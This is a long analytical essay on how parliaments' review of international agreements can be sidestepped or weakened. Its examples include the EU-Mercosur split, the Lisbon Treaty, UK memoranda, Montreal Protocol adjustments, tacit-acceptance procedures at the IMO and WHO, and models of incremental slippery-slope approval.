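The Commission used a different design for Chile in 2023, proposing both a broad mixed agreement that included trade and an interim agreement that repeated the trade part and needed only EU approval. The interim agreement would lapse once every member state had ratified the broad one. The interim agreement took effect in February 2025, after meeting far less opposition than the Mercosur deal later did.

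### The Mercosur agreement

Mercosur is a South American trade bloc, and the EU's agreement is with four of its members: Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. In September 1999, the Council authorised talks on an association agreement, a broad partnership covering trade, political dialogue and cooperation. Such an agreement would need every government's vote and ratification by every member state.

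Governments repeated this position in the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the negotiation and conclusion of EU trade agreements* (2018). The conclusions accepted that the Commission would seek separate trade and investment agreements in future, but said that the agreements already under negotiation with Mexico, Mercosur and Chile "will remain mixed agreements". The Council also kept for itself the decision on whether to split an agreement.

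Negotiators finished the EU-Mercosur agreement in December 2024, and on 3 September 2025 the Commission proposed it as two texts, as it had done with Chile. The partnership agreement covers everything, including trade, and is mixed, so the member states must ratify it as well as the EU. The interim trade agreement contains essentially the same trade obligations but needs only EU approval.

The Commission made a second change in its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2025) by classing the partnership agreement as mainly about trade, transport and cooperation, and concluded that a qualified majority was enough for that text too. The legal basis in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/185* (2026) therefore omits the treaty article on association agreements, which would have required unanimity.

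This second change decided the vote on 9 January 2026. Five governments (France, Poland, Austria, Ireland and Hungary) voted against and Belgium abstained. Together the six represent roughly 31 percent of the EU's population, but blocking a decision takes more than 35 percent. Italy, with about 13 percent, had also been opposed but changed its position after late concessions, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The European Union's Trade Deal with Mercosur*. If Italy had remained opposed, both texts would have failed. If the vote had required unanimity, Ireland alone could have blocked them.

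The two sides signed both agreements on 17 January. Four days later, the European Parliament voted 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreements and the procedure for approving them complied with the EU treaties (European Parliament press release, *EU-Mercosur*, 2026). Some members who voted for the referral wanted only a legal check (Elcano Royal Institute, *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court*), so the vote is a poor guide to whether Parliament will eventually consent.

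Parliament cannot hold its consent vote while the Court is considering the request. But the Council had already authorised provisional application on 9 January, which did not require Parliament's permission. Argentina and Uruguay ratified on 26 February. The next day the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would go ahead with provisional application, according to Reuters' *EU fast-tracks contentious trade deal with South America's Mercosur*.

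Her announcement broke with the EU's practice since 2009 of waiting for Parliament's consent before applying a trade agreement provisionally. The EU had made an exception for the post-Brexit agreement with Britain. Julian Schramm describes this practice in Verfassungsblog's *From Capacity to Necessity* (2026) but defends the decision, arguing that it showed other countries that the EU keeps its commitments. The Centre for European Reform's *The Mercosur deal tests Europe's geoeconomic ambition* had warned that going ahead without a vote would deepen resentment in Parliament.

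Tariffs began to fall on 1 May. On 10 May Poland asked the Court to annul the Council's decision on the interim agreement, and to suspend it in the meantime. The Court's vice-president refused the suspension on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely. The order does not settle whether the decision was lawful (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application*, 2026). Poland's main case and Parliament's request are still pending.

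Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Trotz Überprüfung vom EuGH* reported that the Court's most recent opinions took 16 to 26 months. At that pace, this one would arrive between May 2027 and March 2028. According to la diaria's *Uruguay pidió "voluntad política" y "sentido de equilibrio"* (2026), the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, expects a ruling in 2027 and said in December that the referral "no nos limita en nada" (doesn't limit us at all).

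The Brussels Times' *EU boosts Latin America ties as trade surges under Mercosur* (2026) reports that goods trade rose 18 percent over the first five months, according to the Commission. European exports of some fruits grew by about 30 percent after a 10 percent tariff ended. If Parliament refuses consent in 2028, exporters will lose terms they have used for almost two years.

Parliament can still reject the agreements. Dimitrakos (2026) explains in *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement* that the Council could not then conclude them and would have to repeal its earlier decisions and notify the Mercosur countries. This review comes late, partly because Parliament sent the agreements to the Court.

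### What national parliaments lost

In *The EU-Mercosur splitting* (2025), published that April, Friends of the Earth Europe anticipated the split and called it a "procedural trick" to get round national governments and parliaments. Members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in their *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) and noted that several national parliaments had already passed resolutions against the deal.

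Austria's parliament had gone further in 2019, instructing its government to oppose the agreement in the Council. Under the original mandate, that instruction would have amounted to a veto, but when Austria voted against the agreement in January 2026, it was outvoted.

The motive is hardly disputed. The Centre for European Reform, which is much more sympathetic to the deal, also writes that Commission lawyers wanted to protect trade agreements from "multiple national veto points" after bad experiences with ratification.

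The defenders' legal argument is strong. Gesa Kübek, in Verfassungsblog's *Has the European Parliament Shot Itself in the Foot?* (2026), argues that whether an agreement is mixed depends on its final content, not on what governments intended when talks began. Since the interim agreement covers only trade, the EU must conclude it alone. The Council also approved the change when it voted to sign. Grieger notes that the 1999 mandate already mentioned an interim trade agreement, although members of the European Parliament wrote in their request to the Court that nobody could have anticipated the interim agreement's scope in 1999.

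Kübek will probably be proved right about the law, but a lawful procedure can still be weaker than the one it replaced. The agreement did not escape review altogether, since 21 governments voted for it and the European Parliament can still refuse it. The EU signed both texts on the same day and anyone could read them together, so the problem isn't that the total commitment went unreviewed. The Commission divided the approval between different reviewers but did not spread the commitment over time.

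The split weakened review, but how much national parliaments lost depends on what would have happened otherwise. With a single mixed agreement, the Council could have applied the trade part provisionally, as it did with Canada, and national parliaments would have voted years later, when that part was already being applied. Kübek adds that the European Parliament would have had no formal vote on that provisional application, whereas a separate interim agreement requires its consent. Compared with that outcome, the split moved some power from national parliaments to the European Parliament, which the same citizens elect.

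National governments lost more. Any one of them could have blocked an association agreement before signature, when refusing was easiest. The partnership agreement's new legal basis and the separate trade text removed that veto, and the European Parliament's vote only partly replaces it.

The interim agreement also limits what a national refusal would achieve. It expires only when the partnership agreement enters into force, so if a national parliament rejects the partnership agreement, the interim trade terms will continue. A French deputy who objects to South American beef would not change the terms on beef by voting no. With the Canada agreement, by contrast, a government that formally reported a final refusal could probably end the trade part.

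### A constitution recast as amendments

European governments have also changed who must approve a treaty without dividing its contents between the EU and its members. In October 2004 they signed a treaty establishing a constitution for Europe, which would have replaced the EU's main treaties with a single text. Several governments chose to hold referendums on it. In France, 55 percent of voters rejected it on 29 May 2005, and 62 percent did so in the Netherlands three days later.

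The governments tried again with the Lisbon Treaty, signed in December 2007. They dropped the word "constitution", the articles on the flag and anthem, and the title of foreign minister. They kept most of the institutional changes, including a longer-serving president for the meetings of national leaders, a new formula for qualified majorities and more power for the European Parliament. This time they wrote the changes as amendments to the existing treaties, and the amendments are very hard to follow without the older texts.

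In *Le Monde* in June 2007, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president who had chaired the drafting of the constitution, attacked the idea of "diviser pour ratifier" (divide to ratify) as unworthy of what was at stake. He wrote that the public would be led to adopt, without knowing it, provisions that nobody dared present to it directly. Opponents of the Lisbon Treaty often quote this line, and many people wrongly present it as a confession.

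His second article that year, in October, is better evidence because the new text existed by then. Giscard wrote that lawyers had taken the constitution apart and redistributed its contents as amendments. He compared the result to a toolbox with the same tools in a different order, and said the first purpose of the manoeuvre was to avoid referendums. Giscard had some reason to stress how much of his own work had survived, but most of the institutional provisions do match the constitution's.

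The change in who approved the treaty mattered most in France. French law did not require a referendum for either treaty, and the new president, Nicolas Sarkozy, sent the Lisbon Treaty to parliament, which was expected to approve it. In February 2005 parliament had approved the constitutional changes required by the first treaty by 730 votes to 66, and three years later it approved those for Lisbon by 560 to 181. Sarkozy had announced his plan to use parliament before winning the 2007 election, so voters had some warning, although the election was not a vote on the treaty.

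In Ireland the new format did not avoid a referendum, because the Irish constitution required one. Voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty by 53 percent in June 2008. The other governments then promised that every country would keep a member of the Commission, and gave Ireland guarantees on tax, abortion and military neutrality. In October 2009, 67 percent voted in favour. Critics say that Ireland had to keep voting until it approved the treaty. Ireland was certainly under pressure because it was holding up 26 other countries, though it also won concessions by refusing the first time.

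By the four tests, French and Dutch voters have a good case that review became weaker, since legislators approved much of what those voters had rejected by referendum. The whole package was still reviewed, because Lisbon was a single treaty and every member state ratified all of it. The votes also came in time, because nothing took effect until December 2009, after the last ratification. Germany's ratification had to wait until parliament was given a stronger role in later changes, as the constitutional court required. The format was harder for ordinary readers than for legislators, who had lawyers and consolidated texts to help them.

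Britain's Labour government had promised a referendum on the constitution in its 2005 manifesto, but refused one on Lisbon because it considered Lisbon a different treaty. The House of Commons rejected a referendum by 311 votes to 248 in March 2008. In 2011, under a new government, Parliament passed a law requiring referendums on most further transfers of power to the EU, so later governments could not choose whether to hold one in those cases.

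### British memoranda

For most other treaties, British review is fairly light. Ministers negotiate and ratify them under powers inherited from the Crown. Since 1924 governments have usually laid treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days first, and the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 made this a legal duty, with an exception for urgent cases. If the Commons votes against ratification in that period, the government must give its reasons and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeating the vote. If only the House of Lords objects, the government just has to give its reasons.

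However, a vote takes place only if someone finds time for one, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. A treaty can therefore pass without a debate or vote.

The 2010 act covers only agreements that bind Britain under international law. Ministers can avoid even this limited procedure by signing a non-binding memorandum of understanding. Most memoranda deal with routine cooperation, but some are important.

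In April 2022 Britain and Rwanda signed a memorandum under which Britain would send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, and Rwanda would decide their claims and let those who succeeded stay. The government said a memorandum let the two countries act quickly and change details easily. The Lords committee on international agreements objected that ministers had used a memorandum to make an arrangement with serious consequences for human rights without proper scrutiny by Parliament.

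In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because of the risk that Rwanda would send refugees back to countries where they faced persecution. In December the government responded by signing a binding treaty, which had to go before Parliament. By the end of the year Britain had paid Rwanda £240 million.

In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 to delay ratification until the promised safeguards were in place. Ministers ratified the treaty in April anyway, after Parliament passed a separate law declaring Rwanda safe. A new government abandoned the scheme in July.

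The memorandum was not reviewed under the treaty procedure, and by the time Parliament received a treaty, much of the money had been spent. But the practical loss is harder to judge, since the government had a large majority in the Commons in 2022 and would very likely have got a treaty through. The government could not avoid the courts by choosing a memorandum, because removing people from Britain still had to comply with British law. A memorandum that changes nobody's rights at home may never come before a judge, and then Parliament has to rely on ministers to tell it what they have agreed.

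## Rules changed after ratification without a new vote

Many treaties let the parties change their existing duties at a regular meeting. They do not have to negotiate a new document, as a British minister who wants to avoid a treaty vote otherwise would. A parliament may approve a treaty and find ten years later that it requires much more than it did, although no new treaty came before the members.

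The parties can do this in four main ways. They can adopt an amendment that each state must ratify. They can make an *adjustment*, which changes a treaty's numbers or schedules and binds the parties without new ratification. They can use *tacit acceptance*, under which a change binds every party that does not object before a deadline. Or they can decide together how the existing text applies.

| Method | Who votes | Whom it binds | Deadline | Way out |
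|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | The parties' conference, then each state at home | States that ratify | Usually none | Do not ratify |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | The parties' meeting, by consensus or a special majority | Every party | Takes effect six months after notice | Leave the protocol |
| Tacit acceptance (ship pollution rules) | Two-thirds of the parties voting in a committee | Every party that does not object | At least ten months to object | Object in time |
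| Tacit acceptance (health regulations) | A majority of the World Health Assembly | Every state that does not reject | Ten months to reject | Reject or make a reservation in time |
| Decision on how the text applies | The parties' conference, usually by consensus | Often disputed | Usually takes effect at once | Object at the meeting |

Amendments that need ratification protect legislatures best, but they are slow. In 1995, the parties to the Basel Convention adopted a ban on exporting hazardous waste to poorer countries, but it did not take effect until December 2019. Governments developed the other methods largely to avoid such delays.

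### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can use the easier of its two procedures, called an adjustment, to change the schedule for a chemical already on its lists. They must circulate the proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can vote, and the adjustment passes if two-thirds of those voting support it, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every party, even those that voted against it.

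The adjustments of 7 December 1995 took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, six months after the official notice, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). A party has no right to object afterwards. It can leave the protocol, but that takes a year's notice, so an adjustment can bind a state before its withdrawal takes effect.

The voting rule itself has changed. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large users could block an adjustment. The 1990 London Amendment, which UNEP publishes, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. Either group of countries can now block a change, but no single country can. The parties have so far adopted adjustments by consensus, so they have not used this power to outvote a state.

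An adjustment can turn a partial cut into a phase-out. The original schedule for the main CFCs stopped at half of the 1986 level. In London in June 1990, the parties brought the halving forward to 1995 and added a complete end to consumption in 2000. These changes were in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In 1992 the parties brought the end date forward, and under the protocol's current text industrialised countries had to end consumption in 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

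If a country consumed 100 units of CFCs in 1986, the schedule it ratified allowed it 80 units a year until the middle of 1998 and 50 a year after that. This comes to 575 units from 1996 to 2005. The adjustments reduced the allowance for those years to zero.

A legislature that approved the protocol in 1988 therefore voted for a halving that later became a ban. It could have foreseen this from the aim stated in the preamble and from the article on adjustments, which set no limit on how deep the cuts could go. American legislators also voted on the phase-out as domestic law when they amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. They defined the protocol in that law to include later adjustments, and so accepted limits that nobody had yet proposed.

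### New chemicals and the Kigali vote

Adding a chemical to the lists requires an amendment, and each state has to ratify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022) counts four amendments before Kigali. Every party eventually ratified all four, and the US Senate consented to each. The parties sometimes use both procedures at one meeting. In September 1997 they changed the end date for the pesticide methyl bromide by adjustment, which bound every party after six months' notice, and adopted an amendment on trade licences, which still had to be ratified.

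The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added eighteen hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. Companies had adopted these gases as substitutes for chemicals that the protocol was phasing out. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The amendment requires industrialised countries to cut them by 10 percent at first and by 85 percent from 2036.

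Congress had already put nearly the same schedule into American law in December 2020, before President Biden sent the amendment to the Senate. Some opponents complained at the time that the law was so close to Kigali that it bypassed the Senate's power over treaties. The complaint is weak in one respect, because either house could have refused to pass the law. But the law was part of an enormous spending act, so a member who wanted to vote against the HFC limits would have had to vote against the federal budget as well.

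The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than required. Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who voted for it, explained that existing law already gave the government all the authority it needed (Capito 2022, *Treaty Document No. 117-1*). Refusing would also have restricted American trade, because from 2033 countries that have ratified must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not.

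Before voting on the amendment, the senators agreed, by 96 to 0, to require the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the protocol's list of developing countries, which get later deadlines and financial help. The parties had drawn up that list by an ordinary decision at their first meeting, without a vote in any legislature. The amendment gave the Senate a chance to contest the list thirty-three years later, although China still has its developing-country status.

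### Whether the line follows the size of the change

Whether a change needs ratification does not closely follow the size of the commitment. The parties to the Montreal Protocol turned a halving of the most important CFCs into a ban without going back to legislatures, but in 1999 they needed an amendment, which requires ratification, to add bromochloromethane, a minor chemical with few uses.

The rule draws the line by subject instead, which makes some sense. A legislature that ratifies the protocol knows which chemicals are on the lists, and so do the companies that make them. When the parties add a new family of chemicals, they affect industries that had no reason to follow the earlier debate. Under this rule, those with something to lose get one proper chance to object at the start.

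Each amendment needs its own Senate vote, but once the Senate approves it, the parties can adjust the limits on any chemicals it adds without another vote. By approving Kigali, the Senate allowed a future meeting of the parties to shorten the HFC schedule or turn the 85 percent cut into a ban. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a change could create a mismatch between American law and the treaty, and notes that past adjustments have made phase-outs faster.

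A legislature can keep more control by tying domestic law to a treaty's terms as they stood on a fixed date. When Congress rewrote the American rules on methyl bromide in 1998, it told the government to follow the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and to be no stricter. A later adjustment could still bind the United States internationally, but it would not automatically tighten the domestic schedule.

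### Decisions that fill out the text

Treaty conferences also make hundreds of decisions that do not change any article or schedule. In *The New International Law-Makers*, Wiersema (2009) argues that these decisions "thicken" duties that states have already accepted, and that asking whether the decisions are law misses this effect. Under the 1971 Ramsar Convention on wetlands, for instance, each party is asked to list important wetlands. The treaty's conference has rewritten the listing criteria several times, and it now also directs governments that joined mainly to protect waterbirds to consider fish and river basins.

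In 1979 the parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, created a standing committee to act for them between conferences. According to Bodansky and Diringer, the committee later took on the power to review individual countries and to recommend that others suspend wildlife trade with them, although the treaty does not specifically provide for this penalty.

Parties sometimes change a treaty's rules by decision when the treaty requires an amendment. The Kyoto Protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, but in 2005 its parties adopted a compliance procedure by decision. Under it, a country that missed its target would have 1.3 times its excess emissions deducted from its next allowance. States could still argue that the penalty did not bind them, but no parliament had a vote on it.

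Most conferences decide by consensus, which Wiersema distinguishes from consent because a decision can bind a state that never formally agreed to it. Where the rules allow a vote as a last resort, the conference can go ahead over a state's objection. The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée, in *COPing with Consent* (2002), argues that formal consent explains less and less of how environmental rules develop, and that their legitimacy also depends on whether the process is open and fair. That standard is reasonable for the governments that take part, but a legislature that does not take part gains little from it unless someone reports back.

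### An American court on methyl bromide

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit considered whether such decisions are law in the United States. The case concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Under the 1997 adjustment, industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

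In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tons could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also asked governments to permit new production only where stocks were not enough. The US Environmental Protection Agency authorised the full 7,659 tons, although the stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the whole allowance. It also let farmers without a critical use draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

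The court ruled for the agency because the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act. If they were, the judges argued, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body or other governments could help amend a treaty without the Senate. They avoided this constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments. If the United States made a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, they reasoned, and the three governments later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think that American drivers had a new law to obey.

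The judges also distinguished interpreting a treaty from filling its gaps. A decision that clarifies an ambiguous word might help a court read the treaty, but in their view these decisions supplied details that the treaty left out. The protocol contained only an "agreement to agree", which courts usually will not enforce even in an ordinary contract. Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed how narrow it was, and noted that the case did not settle what American courts owe to the judgments of international tribunals.

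This distinction is hard to apply even to the facts of the case. The protocol allows only production that is "necessary" for critical uses. A rule that farmers must use up a full warehouse first looks very much like an interpretation of "necessary". The court said the details of the exemption did not exist, but another court could plausibly have found them in that word.

The judges did not have to decide whether adjustments raise the same constitutional problem, because both sides agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments. Adjustments do seem to raise it, since they are also new rules that other governments help to make after the Senate has voted, and Congress had accepted all future ones in a definition. The best answer to this problem is probably that Congress expressly chose to include adjustments and can change the definition whenever it likes.

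Under the court's approach, an unreviewed decision cannot become enforceable law unless Congress acts. But the executive branch can accept conditions abroad and then decline to apply them at home, and nobody can challenge this in court.

### A German court on NATO's new strategy

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2001) had to decide when a change is so large that parliament must vote again. NATO's 1949 treaty is mainly a promise of help if a member is attacked. In April 1999 the leaders of NATO's members approved a new strategy that added "crisis response operations", military missions that do not depend on an attack on a member. The German government agreed to it without asking for the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The PDS, a small left-wing party, argued that the government had in effect amended the treaty.

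The judges found that the strategy was not a new treaty, because it had no ratification clause and consisted mostly of analysis and general intentions. They then considered whether the members had amended the old treaty by their conduct. They accepted that crisis operations were "an important expansion of NATO's tasks" that the treaty had not implied, but nothing in the strategy clearly contradicted the treaty or obliged any member to take part in a particular mission.

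The court held that a change that falls short of an amendment needs no new vote, because the government has to be able to act in foreign affairs. But the government may develop the alliance only within what the judges called the "integration programme", which parliament approved when it approved the treaty. A change would go too far if it infringed the treaty's "essential structural decisions" or if it meant that NATO no longer served peace.

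This test measures each change against a very loosely worded treaty, so a series of changes could greatly alter an alliance without any one of them breaking the treaty's structure. The 1999 strategy left out a sentence from its 1991 predecessor confirming that the scope of the alliance and its members' obligations remained unchanged. The judges noticed this and other signs that crisis missions had become core NATO tasks, but still found no amendment. The clearest breach the court described was an alliance preparing wars of aggression.

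The court admitted that governments might change the content of a treaty gradually, but said the Bundestag was not defenceless. It can question ministers, pass resolutions and control the budget, and it must approve new member states and, most importantly, every deployment of German troops. Its members did not get a vote on the general strategy, but they would get one each time Germany sent soldiers abroad. That is a good answer for a military alliance, but it is little help where a change takes effect without any later decision at home, as when a statute automatically updates a chemical limit.

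In *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, Heiko Sauer (2002) writes with disappointment that the Federal Constitutional Court had a chance to strengthen parliament's role in foreign affairs but kept to its earlier position. The court did so again when it rejected as unfounded a challenge, on similar grounds, to German participation in the Afghanistan mission (Federal Constitutional Court 2007).

The idea of a programme with limits does have some force, however. In May 2020 the same court used a related test to hold that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by not properly weighing the economic effects of a huge bond-buying scheme. In July the Bundestag accepted the bank's fuller explanation, and the purchases continued.

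### Silence as acceptance in shipping

Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In the 1974 version, they therefore switched to tacit acceptance for most of the technical rules, so that an amendment would take effect unless enough governments objected.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, works in a similar way. Two-thirds of the parties voting in a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can adopt an amendment to the treaty's technical annexes. Governments then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties have half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

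The tonnage rule gives unusual power to the countries where owners register their ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. A large trading nation with few ships under its own flag can object only for itself, and its ships would probably still have to meet the new rules in other countries' ports.

For decades governments used this procedure mostly for matters such as fuel quality and equipment. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would go much further, setting a standard for the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel and putting a price on emissions, with the money going into a fund. According to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), governments intend it as a new chapter of MARPOL's annex on air pollution. If they adopted it under the usual procedure, shipowners worldwide would face a charge that few legislatures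 had voted on.

Members have not adopted the framework. In October 2025, after the United States threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it, members voted to postpone the decision for a year. They postponed it again on 4 December 2026, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), and talks will continue in 2027.

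One objection concerns the limits of the procedure. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations believe mandatory payments fall outside the air pollution annex altogether. Their objection raises a question close to the German court's about NATO, namely whether states that accepted rules on exhaust gases also accepted a worldwide charge. Supporters can reply that a price on emissions is a way to reduce them. MARPOL does allow the committee to require express acceptance when it adopts an amendment, and some opponents have asked for that. This would return the decision to national governments, but amendments might again stall for lack of acceptances, as they did in the 1960s.

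### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations are rules on detecting, reporting and responding to disease outbreaks. Under the WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt or change such regulations, and they bind every member that does not reject them in time.

In 2022 the assembly used the same procedure to shorten the time for rejecting future amendments from eighteen months to ten. The new deadline applied to every government that did not reject it. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia did reject it and kept the eighteen months. New Zealand's incoming government had promised to do so in its coalition agreement, so that it would have time to test the amendments then under negotiation against the national interest.

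The assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created an alert level called a "pandemic emergency", committed governments to cooperate on finance and access to health products, and set up a committee to oversee how countries carry out the rules. Negotiators had abandoned an early proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's emergency recommendations, so the WHO still could not order a country to close schools or borders.

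The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline for most countries to do so. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the text was broad and vague and risked giving the WHO undue influence over American health policy. The government had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but said the amendments would have bound the country regardless. The amendments took effect for most other states on 19 September 2025.

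Critics of the amendments could fairly say that the safeguard had worked, since a government that disliked them stayed out. But it was a safeguard for the executive branch. Congress had approved American membership of the WHO in 1948, including the rule that silence counts as acceptance. It did not vote on the 2024 amendments, which another president could have accepted by doing nothing.

### Whether parliaments have lost their consent

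Defenders of these procedures say that legislatures agreed to them. The Montreal Protocol already contained the article on adjustments when the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, adds that in return for giving up some control, states get a guaranteed say in later rules through a permanent conference. A government can then make a concession now and hold up the next agreement if others fail to reciprocate. Meyer also notes that decisions that formally bind a dissenting state remain rare. The adjustments under the Montreal Protocol are one of the few well-known exceptions.

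The argument that legislatures agreed in advance to later changes is stronger for the ozone rules than for the health rules. A senator in 1988 could work out that the most the adjustment procedure could lead to was a complete ban on a short list of chemicals, but nobody who approved the WHO's constitution in 1948 could have worked out a similar limit for health regulations.

A right to object is also useful only if a country can bear the consequences of using it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and members had ninety days to opt out. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection a few years later because the United States threatened to take away its fishing rights in American waters. Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote in February 1983 not to object. When Iceland later wanted to resume commercial whaling, the deadline had long passed.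 It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, which several members refused to recognise.

Iceland's legislators made the choice themselves, but in most countries the power to object belongs to a minister, and a parliament that wants a say has to arrange it in advance. Dutch law, for example, exempts changes to a treaty's technical annexes from parliamentary approval unless parliament reserved a vote when it approved the treaty. The rule seems sensible, but it depends on members guessing at that point which annex will matter in twenty years.

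## Whether reviewers notice a large change made in small steps

A parliament that reserved a vote on every annex could refuse each change. But it might still approve, one at a time, a series of changes that it would have refused as a single package. A simple numerical example shows when this can happen.

### A legislature that wants 4

Suppose a single number measures how much a country commits to, from 0 for no treaty to 9 for everything its negotiators want. The legislature's ideal is 4, and its loss is the distance between 4 and the result. Its loss is 4 with no treaty and 5 with the full treaty, so it refuses the full treaty if the government presents it as a package.

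The government then offers the same treaty in three steps of 3. The legislature accepts the first, which reduces its loss from 4 to 1. It refuses the second, because moving to 6 would raise its loss to 2. The legislature therefore avoids the full treaty and ends up closer to what it wanted than it did with the package.

Now suppose the country would lose 4 if it stopped at any point after the first step, perhaps because its treaty partners would close their markets to its exports.

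| Current position | Loss if the legislature stops | Loss at the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 |

A legislature that looks only one step ahead compares the two losses in each row, accepts all three steps and ends at 9. One that looks further ahead sees that it would go on from 6 to 9, and that it would lose 5 once it reached 3, whether it stopped there or continued. It would lose only 4 by staying at 0, so it refuses the first step.

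By looking ahead, this legislature avoids 9, but it also gives up the 3 it would have liked. The law professor Eugene Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency. *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how people who favour a first measure may oppose it because they fear it will lead to a second. Governments that want modest treaties therefore have a reason to make later steps easy to refuse.

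The outcome depends heavily on the stopping cost. If it is 2 instead of 4, a legislature with foresight takes the first step and then stops. Its total loss, including the stopping cost, is 3, which is better than the loss of 4 it would have with no treaty. A short-sighted legislature goes on to 6 before it stops and loses 4, the same as if it had never started.

The example also assumes that the legislature's ideal stays at 4. If the first step works well and the ideal rises to 8, the legislature will accept 9 even when it can stop without penalty. It would then have accepted 9 as a package too. Its votes look the same as those of the short-sighted legislature, so a record of three approvals cannot show whether review failed. A more useful test is whether the members would go back to 0 if they could do so without penalty. At 9, they would go back if their ideal were still 4, but not if it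 had risen to 8.

Finally, the legislature has to know how far the earlier steps have taken it. If the members judge each step of 3 as though they were starting from 0, they will accept all three steps, even if their ideal is fixed and there is no penalty for stopping.

### How one step makes the next more likely

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines how one legal decision can lead to another that supporters of the first did not want. The article is about domestic law, but several of the mechanisms it describes apply to treaties. In *Slippery Slope June*, part of a later serialisation of the article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh stresses that there are many such mechanisms and that many have little to do with reasoning by analogy.

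One of them is cost. A first step may pay for something that makes the next step cheap. Suppose a treaty sends inspectors into chemical plants, and a later one would extend the inspections to drug laboratories. Hiring and training the inspectors is expensive, but sending them to a few more buildings is not. A parliament of 100 members might divide like this:

| Members | Chemical plants only | Adding laboratories later | Both at once |
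|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who want inspections at any price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 who want to protect drug companies' secrets | Yes | No | No |
| 30 who object mainly to the expense | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | 70 | 70 | 40 |

The parliament would refuse the package by 60 votes to 40, but it approves each step by 70 to 30. No member changes their mind or overlooks anything, and the parliament could stop partway without penalty. The earlier example excluded this possibility by treating the legislature as one person. The 30 members who care about secrets could have prevented the result only by voting against chemical plant inspections, which they wanted.

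A first step can also change attitudes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, people tend to assume that the reasons behind an existing rule are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on what they believe those reasons were. If a parliament closes a fishing ground to protect young cod, ministers may later cite the closure as proof that parliament favours protecting the seabed. Members who change their minds only because the closure exists have learned nothing from it, unlike those who change their minds because the cod recovered.

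Small changes may also attract too little attention. Legislators have limited time and can reasonably spend it on large measures. Opponents who object to a small step risk looking extreme. A series of small cuts to a fishing fleet could pass this way.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* begins with voting rules, the clearest case of a decision that shifts political power. When European governments gave up their vetoes on a subject, no single government could block later laws on it. A treaty can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument, as when companies that had developed substitutes for CFCs stood to gain from further limits on CFCs. But the shift can instead favour opponents of further steps. The partial test ban, for example, removed most of the fallout that had made voters want a complete ban.

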